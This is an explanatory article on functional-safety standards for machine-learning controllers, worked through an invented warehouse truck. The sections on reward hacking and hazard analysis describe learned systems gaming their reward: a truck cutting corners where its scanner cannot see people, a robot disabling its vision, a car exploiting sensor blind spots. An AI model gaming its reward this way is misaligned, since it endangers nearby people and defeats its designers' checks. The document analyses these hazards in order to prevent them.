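# Functional-safety management of machine learning components in safety-critical systems

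## What functional safety requires and how a machine learns from reward

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with machines whose safety depends on electronics and software working correctly. It covers, for example, a factory press that stops when a hand breaks a light beam, or a valve that shuts automatically when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The basic standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Many industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61511 for process plants.

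Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems, as Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety*. Software was harder to inspect than wiring and easier to change carelessly, and its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition triggered them. IEC 61508 grew out of this dispute and gave industry an agreed way to use programmable electronics. Machine learning revives these doubts, and reinforcement learning does so most strongly because its components try actions and adjust their behaviour to increase a numerical reward.

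The running example is an invented but ordinary machine, a driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. A learned controller chooses its speed and route. The truck also has a protective stop, which does not use machine learning. A laser scanner monitors the floor ahead, and simple fixed logic cuts the drive and applies the brakes when anyone comes too close.

### Hazard, risk and failure

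The core definitions of IEC 61508 reappear in ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on functional safety and AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces that report's text unchanged. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the spinning drum and the water are hazards, and someone opening the door mid-cycle is the hazardous event. For the truck, the hazard is a heavy moving mass, and a worker stepping out from between two racks into its path is a hazardous event.

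Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk is the level people accept in a particular context, given the current state of the art. Safety therefore does not require zero risk, and the accepted level can change as technology does.

IEC 61508 calls the machine the equipment under control. For the truck, that is the chassis, motor and forks. The system that controls the machine during normal work, here the learned controller, counts as separate from the equipment. A safety function is also separate, and must bring the equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, in respect of a specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. Because each safety function addresses a specific event, the truck's protective stop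 deals with a person in its path but not with a pallet sliding off the forks.

Lundteigen points out that a control function falls within functional safety if safety depends on it running continuously in normal operation. For example, if the scanner cannot detect anything round a blind corner and the warehouse relies on the learned controller to slow down there, the controller is performing a safety function, even if the drawings don't label it as one.

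Safety functions are only one way to lower risk. Under IEC 61508, designers first look for an inherently safe design, such as a lower top speed or separate aisles for people. They then add guards and protective devices, and finally give information to users. Functional safety belongs to the second step, and TR 5469 provides no method for using AI in the other two.

Engineers treat random and systematic failures very differently. TR 5469 doesn't define random failure, but the *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces a definition from another ISO document. Nobody can predict an individual random failure with certainty, but the rate may be predictable, which allows engineers to calculate probabilities. A worn-out relay contact is a typical example. A systematic failure has a definite cause and happens every time the right conditions occur. Only a change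 to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or something similar will remove it. If the installer mounts the scanner too high to detect a kneeling person on every truck in the fleet, every truck will miss kneeling people, and a second scanner at the same height will miss them too.

When safety functions were implemented in hardware, engineers worried mostly about random failures. As these functions moved into software, engineers turned their attention to systematic failures. A learned controller's mistakes are mainly systematic. If the trained policy misjudges a certain corner, every truck running a copy will tend to misjudge it, and redundant hardware will not help.

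### How reliable a safety function has to be

IEC 61508 assigns a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (least demanding) to 4, to each safety function rather than to the machine as a whole. Each level sets a numerical limit on failures, and the measure depends on how often the function has to act. For functions in low-demand mode, which act less than once a year on average, the measure is the average probability that the function fails when needed (PFD). The measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) for functions in high-demand mode, which act once a year or more, and for those in continuous mode, which run as part of normal operation.

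| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand (PFD) | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | at least 10⁻⁹, below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | at least 10⁻⁴, below 10⁻³ | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | at least 10⁻³, below 10⁻² | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | at least 10⁻², below 10⁻¹ | at least 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³, which lies in the SIL 2 band. It may fail once in 200 demands. If a demand arises once a year, the hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years, so the function reduces the risk by a factor of 200.

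People walk in front of a warehouse truck many times a shift, so its protective stop belongs in the right-hand column. At SIL 2, the stop is allowed one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. A fleet of a hundred trucks running round the clock operates for 876,000 hours a year, so a protective stop somewhere in the fleet could fail dangerously once every 14 months to 11 years.

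Lundteigen notes that PFD and PFH do not capture every type of failure, and that they rely on uncertain data and on assumptions about how well testing works. The main gap is systematic faults, so a SIL also sets requirements for the hardware architecture, software methods, procedures and support tools, which are more numerous and stricter at SIL 3 than at SIL 1. Because software faults are systematic, assurance for software depends mostly on these requirements and much less on the numerical target.

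### The safety life cycle

IEC 61508 arranges all this work in sixteen phases, which run from the first idea to the scrapyard.

The US Particle Accelerator School (USPAS, 2012) teaches that engineers use the concept phase (1) to learn about the equipment and its physical and legal surroundings and to look for likely sources of hazard, and scope definition (2) to set the boundaries of the system and the range of hazards to consider. For the truck, somebody has to decide whether the racks, the pedestrian doors and the software that hands out orders lie inside the boundary. Drawing the boundary too tightly is a known mistake, because the analysis then misses the interactions that cause accidents. Hazard and risk analysis (3), often called HARA (hazard analysis and risk assessment), lists the hazardous events and rates their risk. Engineers then write the overall safety requirements (4) and allocate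 them (5) to particular safety functions, each with its SIL, and to other measures.

Three planning phases follow, for operation and maintenance (6), validation (7), and installation and commissioning (8). In phase 9 the engineers write the safety requirements specification for the electronic safety systems, which states what each safety function must do and at what integrity. They build those systems in phase 10, and phase 11 covers everything else that reduces risk, such as a barrier along an aisle. Installation and commissioning (12) and overall safety validation (13) take place on site, with the measures working together. Operation and maintenance (14) comes next and, in Lundteigen's account, can last 10 to 30 years. During that time the operator collects failure data and recalculates whether each function still meets its SIL. Any modification or retrofit (15) sends the work back to the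 earliest phase the change affects. Decommissioning (16) ends the cycle.

The later phases depend on the specification from phase 9. Engineers build to it, verify against it, and must keep it up to date for as long as the system exists.

### Learning from reward

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the method's basic loop. At each time step *t*, the controller receives the state *s*ₜ, which describes the situation. For the truck, the state consists of its position, speed and load, and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The controller chooses an action *a*ₜ, such as braking or turning left. The surroundings then change, and the controller receives a new state and a numerical reward *r*ₜ. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. In practice, the controller often works from a partial view of the state, since a scanner shows what is in front of the truck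 but not what is behind the next rack.

Suppose the designers give the truck 10 points for each delivered pallet, subtract 0.1 for each second that passes and subtract 100 for a collision. The controller should not simply grab the largest reward available now, because a good route pays off only at the end. What counts is the return, the sum of rewards from now until the task ends at time *T*, with later rewards counting for less:

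$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards and penalties, including the penalty for a foreseeable accident, count in the present decision. At 0, only the immediate reward matters, and the closer γ is to 1, the more of the future the controller takes into account. Murphy notes that with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. On the truck, a collision five seconds away is 50 steps off. Since 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.08, the 100-point penalty counts for only about 8 points in the present decision. With γ = 0.99, it counts for about 60.

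The goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Maximizing this average allows safety to be traded for other rewards. Suppose a shortcut through a pedestrian aisle saves the truck 20 seconds, worth 2 points. Leaving discounting aside, the shortcut raises the expected return whenever it adds less than a 2% chance of a collision. Someone trained in functional safety would instead set a limit on the added chance of a collision, far below 2%.

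One standard way to find a good policy is Q-learning. The controller keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return that follows from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward *r* and a new state *s′*, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the action's value as estimated from this step and the old estimate, and η sets how much of that difference the update closes. Over many steps, the effect of a reward or a crash spreads back to the estimates for the decisions that led to it. Other methods adjust the policy directly, or first learn a model of the surroundings and plan with it.

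All of them need experience of actions whose value is still uncertain. A controller that always exploits, taking the action with the best current estimate, may never try a quicker route, so it also has to explore. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes the action with the best estimate most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. With ε at 0.05, a truck controller that makes ten decisions a second and has five actions to choose from will pick each action, including full acceleration, at least 360 times an hour on average. Most of those moments are harmless, but the method picks random actions regardless of whether someone is standing in front of the truck.

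Boltzmann exploration chooses actions with higher estimated rewards more often. Murphy compares it with ε-greedy for two actions with estimated rewards of 1 and 9. With ε at 0.1, ε-greedy picks the action with the lower estimate 5% of the time, while Boltzmann exploration almost never does. This helps only to the extent that the estimates are accurate, and early in training most are not.

### Reward hacking and unsafe exploration

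The two hazards that concern safety engineers here both follow from how a machine learns from reward. Reward hacking means scoring highly by behaving in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Unsafe exploration means trying actions during learning that can cause harm.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) established the two terms in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their running example was an office cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its vision, which is reward hacking. It may also put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways to mop, which is unsafe exploration. They called the second problem "safe exploration", after the goal, as does TR 5469. Neither idea was new in 2016. They described safe exploration as arguably the most studied problem on their list,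 but found less earlier work on reward hacking.

Sorting the problems this way helps an engineer know where to look. Reward hacking comes from a wrong objective, so it would persist even with perfect learning and unlimited data, and more training may well make it worse. Unsafe exploration can happen even with a flawless objective, because the harm comes from what the controller does before it has learned which actions to avoid. If learning is offline, meaning that it ends before the truck goes into service, exploration ends then too. Online learning continues during operation, so exploration can continue on the warehouse floor.

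### A policy without a specification

The specification for the protective stop might read, "On detecting a person within three metres, remove drive power and bring the truck to a standstill within 1.5 seconds." An engineer can trace that sentence to a circuit, a test and a test result. The learned controller has no such sentence. According to TR 5469, machine learning replaces a formal specification with the choice of training data and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), so a given behaviour cannot be traced to an individual statement. In reinforcement learning, the reward and the controller's own experience take the specification's place. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) states that the reward function "implicitly defines all objectives, including safety".

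Senczyszyn and colleagues also explain why the usual analysis methods are of little use for policies learned end to end. Conventional control software separates perception, path planning and motor control, so analysts can examine how each part might fail. A policy learned end to end turns sensor readings directly into actions, which leaves few components to examine. This limits fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of component failures.

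*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adds that such a component is so closely tied to the behaviour of the whole system that its safety requirements overlap with the system's. The paper's proposed method makes use of this overlap, because trying to write each safety requirement into the reward shows which ones are hard to express that way. For example, "Do not hit anyone" is easy to write as a penalty, but "Give way to a person who looks about to cross" is much harder.

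Engineers can and should still write requirements for the truck as a whole, but they lack a description of the controller that would let them show it meets those requirements without trying every situation. The word "failure" also becomes harder to apply. In the definitions that Egawa and Mariani present, a unit fails when it can no longer provide a required function or when it operates other than as required. A truck that cuts through the pedestrian aisle to save 20 seconds has no broken part and is doing what its reward encourages. Whether it has failed depends on a requirement that quite possibly nobody wrote down.

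## Deciding which documents apply and how the component is classed

Several published documents set out what an engineer should do with a learned controller that has no specification, but some only give advice, others are still drafts, and the standard with the most authority dates from 2010.

### What each kind of document can require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC publish several kinds of document. An International Standard has the broadest agreement behind it, because national bodies vote on it. It usually contains requirements, which a company must meet before it can claim conformity. A technical specification (TS) can also contain requirements. ISO and the IEC publish one when the subject is still developing or when they cannot yet get enough support for a standard. A publicly available specification (PAS) can contain requirements too. It answers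 an urgent market need, and often only the experts in one working group have to agree on it. ISO has to convert or withdraw it within six years. A technical report (TR) contains no requirements. Nemko, a certification firm, describes TR 5469 as a source of non-mandatory guidance and best practice.

These documents are binding only when a law or a contract refers to them. In the European Union, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the matching rules. IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, as the consultancy Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) points out, but companies use it widely and pay third parties, such as Germany's TÜV organisations, to assess components against it. It is also a basic safety publication, so committees build on it when they write standards for their own industries.

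National adoption can blur these distinctions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted TR 5469 in June 2024 and says in the foreword that "International Standard" should be read as "Indian Standard" wherever the words refer to the document. Germany's standards body, DIN (2025), published its adoption in July 2025. The adopted text is still advice, so a contract that requires compliance with TR 5469 imposes very little obligation.

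### Where the documents stand

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current, but a third edition is nearly finished. Voting on Part 1 (general requirements) and Part 3 (software) closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new edition should make clearer how far the standard covers machine learning. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft that the British standards body BSI put out for comment, includes software of "technology class I" in its scope. It includes class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of a forthcoming specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it extends the idea of a SIL to the hardware that runs the software but leaves the software itself out of scope. These classes come from TR 5469, a report that contains no requirements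 but will help define the standard's scope if this wording survives.

TS 22440 will have three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and none of the parts seems to have been published by early December. DIN describes Part 1 as a companion to the applicable functional safety standards, so it will not replace them. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, developers of class II software may need a specification that is not yet available.

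Carmakers have more guidance. ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 (2022) covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous, for instance because the software misreads a scene. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that the standard did not address machine learning's particular features, and recommended that it allow learning only in individual components. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. According to its introduction (ISO, 2024), it leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards and focuses on arguing that the AI elements are safe. Its chapter on deriving safety requirements has a long section on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but no equivalent section on reinforcement learning.

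On 10 February 2026, ISO marked the document for revision and registered proposals for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements (ISO, 2026).

A car standard with numerical limits may follow. Chinese state media reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that experts from China and the United States will jointly lead a new international standard on AI safety in cars. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cited a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which developers would divide among the AI subsystems. That rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, is ten times the upper limit for SIL 1, but the two figures are not directly comparable because an incident is not necessarily a dangerous failure.

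The warehouse truck falls under machinery standards such as IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, and under ISO 3691-4, which is specific to driverless industrial trucks. None of the car documents covers it. TR 5469 can serve as advice on its learned component.

Aviation has been stricter. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, among the standards that bar AI at high integrity levels. EASA, the European aviation regulator, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on guidance for machine learning in aircraft. A developer of a learned flight controller should assume that reinforcement learning is out of scope unless the guidance explicitly includes it.

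### The entry on "fault correction"

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence in one row of a table. The table is in Part 3, which grades software techniques for each SIL, and the row lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as a technique for software architecture. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard neither recommends the technique nor advises against it at SIL 1. From SIL 2 upwards it is "not recommended", but a developer can still use it if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

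Readers differ on what the row covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* takes it to mean AI in general. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes it to mean only AI that corrects faults and reconfigures a control system after a fault. The description of the technique in Part 7 supports the narrower reading. It covers fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervisory actions, on the assumption that "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications". That sounds like an expert system with rules that engineers can read, rather than a truck controller that has learned to drive from rewards.

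Winning this argument would not help a developer much. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* also explains the standard's caution about AI, which can make it harder to achieve correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design. A learned driving policy makes all of these harder to achieve, whether or not it corrects faults.

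Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the tables in IEC 61508-3 row by row and explains how each technique applies to AI. For fault correction, it notes only that the requirement is under review for future editions. The next row, on dynamic reconfiguration, is also under review, but the annex gives the example of a robot that keeps learning on its own. Such a robot is dynamically reconfiguring its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas regular updates go through a managed process. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 also discourages dynamic reconfiguration from SIL 2 upwards. The dynamic reconfiguration row can therefore apply to a controller that learns online even if the fault correction row does not.

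The annex lists most other techniques simply as applicable to AI. For a minority, such as coding standards and static analysis, it distinguishes the parts of an AI component that stay the same across uses, such as mathematical libraries, from those that depend on the use, chiefly the trained model. Ordinary coding rules work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model. Formal verification (proving properties mathematically) is "hardly possible" for the whole system. Full structural test coverage is possible but less informative than usual. A neural network performs much the same calculations for every input, so a few tests can run nearly every line of code without revealing how the truck responds to a person on a ladder.

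*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that standards such as IEC 61508 try to make software reliable by making its design more rigorous, but the design of a learning model determines only how it learns, not what it will learn.

The annex offers one way around the difficulty, which is to break the task into measurable steps, as existing standards for devices that detect people do. "Detect all pedestrians" is hard to specify because someone has to decide who counts as a pedestrian, for example whether a person in a wheelchair does. Engineers can trace and test a measurable step, such as a requirement that a certain number of pixels return a value within a stated tolerance, regardless of the technology.

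### Usage levels

Clause 6 of TR 5469 gives an example scheme that classifies AI along two axes. The first is the usage level, which depends on the role the AI plays. The truck examples here are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | A neural network that recognises people and triggers the protective stop |
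| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A diagnostic program that watches the scanner for signs of wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A tool that learns braking thresholds, which then run as fixed logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A program that searches a simulator for dangerous encounters for engineers to review |
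| C | Not part of a safety function, but able to affect one indirectly | A controller whose driving style changes how often the protective stop has to act |
| D | Not part of a safety function and unable to affect one, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A program that compiles delivery statistics |

The same trained network can belong to level A1 on one truck and level C on another. Within a level, the scrutiny a component needs also depends on its exact role. For example, a diagnostic program that provides the only warning of a failing scanner deserves more scrutiny than one of many programs that would give that warning. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't adopt the levels, but ISO equates the uses the document covers with levels A1, A2 and C.

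### Technology classes and the limit on learning

The second axis is the technology class, which depends on how well engineers can show that the component has the properties safety requires. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that make up for what the standards lack. For Class III, engineers cannot identify such requirements and methods. Combining the two axes gives the following scheme, condensed from TR 5469.

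| Usage level | Learning | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Offline only | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No known way to reduce risk enough as of January 2024 |
| D | Online possible | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The original table has a separate row for each level, but the Class II cells from A1 to C all contain the same words, "appropriate set of requirements". A controller that makes safety decisions clearly needs a different set from a tool that only finds test cases for engineers, and the developer has to work out how the two sets should differ.

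The learning method alone does not determine the class either. Suppose engineers divide the warehouse floor into 50 zones and use four speed bands and five bands of distance to the nearest obstacle. That makes 1,000 states, so with five actions, Q-learning fills a table of 5,000 values. An engineer can look up and check the chosen action for every state, and TR 5469 treats such after-the-fact analysis as a possible route to Class I. If the team instead trains a neural network on raw scanner readings, nobody can check the policy by reading it. The network belongs in Class II or Class III, although the software libraries it runs on may still be Class I.

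The boundary between Class II and Class III is the hard one to draw, because it depends on whether adequate methods exist. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, regards how to verify and validate machine learning systems in safety-critical uses as an open question. Two competent assessors could therefore put the same network in different classes.

The table's footnotes allow only static learning (during development) for levels A1 to C, and allow dynamic learning (during operation) only at level D. The introduction to TR 5469 explains why. If a model keeps improving in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested, and the test results no longer support the claim that it is safe.

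The rest of TR 5469 is less categorical. Clause 8.2 advises careful consideration before systems that change their own behaviour are used at levels A to C, which seems inconsistent with the footnotes that exclude them. Because the document contains no requirements, ignoring a footnote is not in itself a breach, but the developer would still have to explain to an assessor why evidence about an earlier policy applies to the current one.

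The footnotes keep exploration out of normal service, but they don't make it safe before release. A truck that practises on a real floor at that stage is learning offline, and it can still run someone over. The footnotes also don't address reward hacking, because a frozen policy keeps any bad behaviour it learned from its reward.

### How a Class II component gets acceptance criteria

A Class II component needs acceptance criteria that the existing standards do not supply. Clause 7 sets out a way to derive them, called the three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge (including through training) from the data and human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs.

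At each stage the developers choose the properties they want and break them down into narrower topics. They find methods for dealing with each topic and derive acceptance criteria from those methods, with numerical thresholds where possible. For the truck, the result might include these criteria, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
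| Acquiring data | The simulated truck brakes like the real one | Compare stopping distances at full load | No simulated distance is more than 5% shorter than the measured one |
| Inducing knowledge | Training gives consistent results | Train ten times from different random starting points | All ten policies slow down before every blind corner in the tests |
| Generating outputs | The truck moves slowly near people | Replay recorded encounters through the final policy | Speed never exceeds 0.3 metres per second within two metres of a person |

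The criteria then go into an overall argument, such as a safety case, which has to show that they fit a risk criterion that doesn't depend on the technology. One such criterion is ALARP, under which risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Another is GAMAB, a French abbreviation for the rule that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. This step is difficult because a truck could meet all three criteria in the table without its engineers knowing whether it hits someone once in a thousand hours or once in a million.

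Reinforcement learning also fits awkwardly into the three stages. A note in TR 5469 states that the diagram of the principle leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are closely tied into decisions or that change the real-world situation. In reinforcement learning, such a loop produces the training data. The policy's actions determine which states it encounters, so each update changes the data for the next, and the first stage does not finish before the second begins. If the truck learns early on to avoid the pedestrian aisle, its later data will contain few pedestrians. A criterion for the data therefore has to cover both the initial quality of the simulator and what the truck encounters throughout training.

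The reward also needs criteria. It fits most naturally in the second stage, as human knowledge, where the developers should check it as carefully as they check the data.

### The truck's controller, classed three ways

Depending on how the engineers design the rest of the warehouse, the truck's learned controller can belong to level A1, C or D.

At a blind corner where the warehouse relies on the controller to slow the truck down, the controller performs a safety function (A1). TR 5469 allows this for a policy trained offline if the team can justify Class I or Class II. If the hazard analysis puts the function at SIL 2, it must have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. For a corner that a truck passes 20 times an hour, that means the controller must fail dangerously less than once in 20 million passes. The team would also have to answer any assessor who thinks the 2010 entry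 on AI covers the controller. Under the draft third edition, TS 22440 would also apply to a Class II policy. There is no route to compliance for a Class III policy.

Everywhere else, the controller is classed at level C. The protective stop guards against collisions and the controller only drives, but its driving still affects safety because it determines how often the stop has to act (the demand rate). TR 5469 uses a change in this rate as its example of level C.

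The effect can be large. Suppose the scanner has a blind spot for certain postures and misses one person in 100,000. If the controller keeps well away from people and the stop has to act ten times an hour, it will miss someone about once in 10,000 hours. If the controller passes close to people and the stop has to act 100 times an hour, it will miss someone about once in 1,000 hours, even though the stop is unchanged. It therefore makes sense that level C permits only offline learning, because a controller that kept learning could undo the assumptions behind the stop's design.

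At level C, a conventional safety function does not make the learned controller irrelevant. The table provides no more for a Class III component at level C than at level A1. A team with an opaque neural network and an excellent protective stop still has to find enough additional methods to argue for Class II, or show that the controller belongs to level D.

**As a fully segregated function (D).** At level D, the controller can belong to any class and can keep learning in service, provided it has no impact on the safety function. TR 5469 gives the example of a sandbox or hypervisor, software that keeps programs on the same computer apart. This stops the controller from overwriting the protective stop's memory, but not from driving towards someone. On a moving machine, the two functions remain connected through the machine's motion even when their software is separated.

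Keeping people out can stop the truck's driving from creating demands on the safety function. If the truck works behind a fence and opening any gate cuts its power, the demands come from people opening gates. The controller could then learn online inside the fence, provided that the fence can withstand a collision and that the truck cannot seriously damage anything inside, since harm includes damage to property.

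Another option is to let the learned component choose only the order of deliveries and leave the driving to fixed logic. But if the chosen order sends the truck through the pedestrian aisle more often, the demand rate rises and the component is back at level C. The component reaches level D only if fixed rules also limit those crossings, or if every possible order produces the same exposure.

A truck that shares its floor with people will therefore usually be at level C, and at level A1 wherever the site depends on the controller to behave safely. To find those places, the engineers have to list the hazardous events and work out what prevents each one, since they cannot tell from the controller's software. They then have to check whether the usage level they started with still holds.

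## Finding the hazards in the reward and in exploration

A hazard analysis starts from events that could hurt someone and works back to their causes. Reward hacking and unsafe exploration can't be entered directly on its worksheet as hazards because neither is an event on the warehouse floor. An analyst who lists reward hacking as a hazard can't rate its severity, because it could lead the truck to waste time or to crush someone's foot.

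### From the cause to the injury

Suppose the designers subtract 5 points from the truck's reward whenever its scanner measures a person less than a metre away. The scanner covers the floor ahead of the truck but not its sides. When the truck swings wide round the end of a rack, the scanner detects anyone standing there. If the penalty applies on one pass in 50, it lowers the reward by an average of 0.1 points a pass. On a tight turn, the same people end up beside the truck, out of the scanner's view, so the penalty applies on one pass in 500 and lowers the average reward by 0.01 points. The tight turn is also two seconds quicker, which adds 0.2 points. It scores 0.29 points more per corner on average, so training will favour it.

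Unsafe exploration takes a different route to an injury. The table sets out one chain for each problem.

| | Reward hacking | Unsafe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The penalty for closeness relies on a scanner that does not cover the truck's sides | The controller tries random actions while people can walk onto the practice floor |
| Behaviour | The policy takes corners tightly | The controller tries full acceleration from a standstill |
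| Hazardous event | The truck cuts a corner with a person beside it | The truck sets off towards a technician who is moving a marker |
| Harm | The truck crushes the person against the rack | The truck breaks the technician's leg |
| When | On any shift after release, on every truck | During training, before release |

In both chains the hazard is the same heavy moving mass, and an analyst can rate only the hazardous event.

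The protective stop does not save the person in the first chain, because it uses the same scanner as the penalty. Training has steered the truck towards positions where the scanner fails to register people, so close passes and missed detections tend to happen together. An analyst who treated them as independent would multiply two small probabilities and get a combined probability that is too low.

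The second chain is easy to leave out because a hazard analysis of the finished truck covers pickers and visitors, whereas exploration endangers technicians at a training site months earlier. TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) warns about a system that controls process parameters and explores at random without being properly disconnected from the dangerous process. It rates the risk as equal to or greater than that of a self-learning robot.

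Keeping people away from the practice floor can lead to another hazard. TR 5469 notes that enforcing safety rules during training limits what the component can learn about unsafe situations. A truck that has never trained near people may behave badly when it first encounters them in service.

Reward hacking can also cause harm by omission. In TR 5469's example, a camera system earns reward for detecting people, so it keeps following the people it has found and may miss a critical event outside its view. An analyst who looks only at what the component does will not find this hazard.

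### Fault or insufficiency

For a car, it is not obvious whether the flawed penalty is a malfunction, which ISO 26262 would cover, or a weakness in a system that works as designed, which ISO 21448 would cover.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki considered this kind of case. Their example was a self-driving car that loses points for driving too close to other cars and learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that it cannot "see" how close it is getting. ISO 26262 counts a danger as a hazard only if it comes from a malfunction. Salay and his co-authors argued that hazards like this one may be unique to machine learning but still fit the standard, because they can be traced to faults, in this case in the reward function. They argued that the resulting failures are not new either, since the component gives an incorrect output for some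 input, as faulty software usually does. They recommended a broader definition of hazard for a different reason, which is that drivers can grow complacent about automation when nothing has malfunctioned.

An engineer who accepts this reading has to treat the reward as part of the safety-related design, review it as rigorously as the rest of the software, find the fault and show that the correction removed it. This is difficult because, as with the shortcut through the pedestrian aisle, behaviour is a fault only if it violates a requirement. The tight turn would clearly violate a written rule that the truck must stay at least a metre from people on every side, but a team that wrote only a reward has no such rule.

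ISO 21448 avoids this difficulty by addressing whether the intended function is good enough. It pairs functional insufficiencies with triggering conditions that together could lead to hazardous behaviour, according to passages reproduced in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025). For the truck, the insufficiency is a penalty that ignores people at its sides, and the triggering condition is a person standing on the inside of a corner. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) explain in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard's hazard analysis covers inadequate performance, poor situational awareness and foreseeable misuse, while the analysis in ISO 26262 covers only electrical and electronic failures. They also describe how a mismatch between the designers' objectives and what a model actually learned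 can give a system unintended functions, which is close to reward hacking.

On this reading, the engineer searches for triggering conditions, changes the function where the risk is too high, and uses tests to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This takes longer than correcting a fault, and it is harder to tell when the work is finished.

A penalty with the wrong sign is clearly a fault. The scanner penalty works exactly as its designers wrote it, so it fits ISO 21448 better. Treating it as a fault is also risky in practice, because a team can correct the penalty, close the entry in its records and retrain, and the new policy may exploit a different gap. A team that treats the reward as insufficient until tests show otherwise keeps looking for gaps. The warehouse team does not have to choose between the two readings, because IEC 61508 counts mistakes in the safety requirements specification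 among the causes of systematic failure.

ISO/PAS 8800 uses both readings. In the draft text, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), engineers handle malfunctions of an AI system through an adapted ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies through an extended ISO 21448. The document adds a causal model of how insufficiencies arise and focuses its own safety analysis on them. Hazard analysis stays with the vehicle-level standards, so a carmaker must identify the tight turn as a hazardous event before ISO/PAS 8800 can help.

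ISO 21448 does not cover some learned controllers, because it applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings through sensors and processing algorithms. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. Similarly, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors. If a component outside ISO 21448 exploited its reward, engineers would have to argue insufficiency through ISO/PAS 8800 alone.

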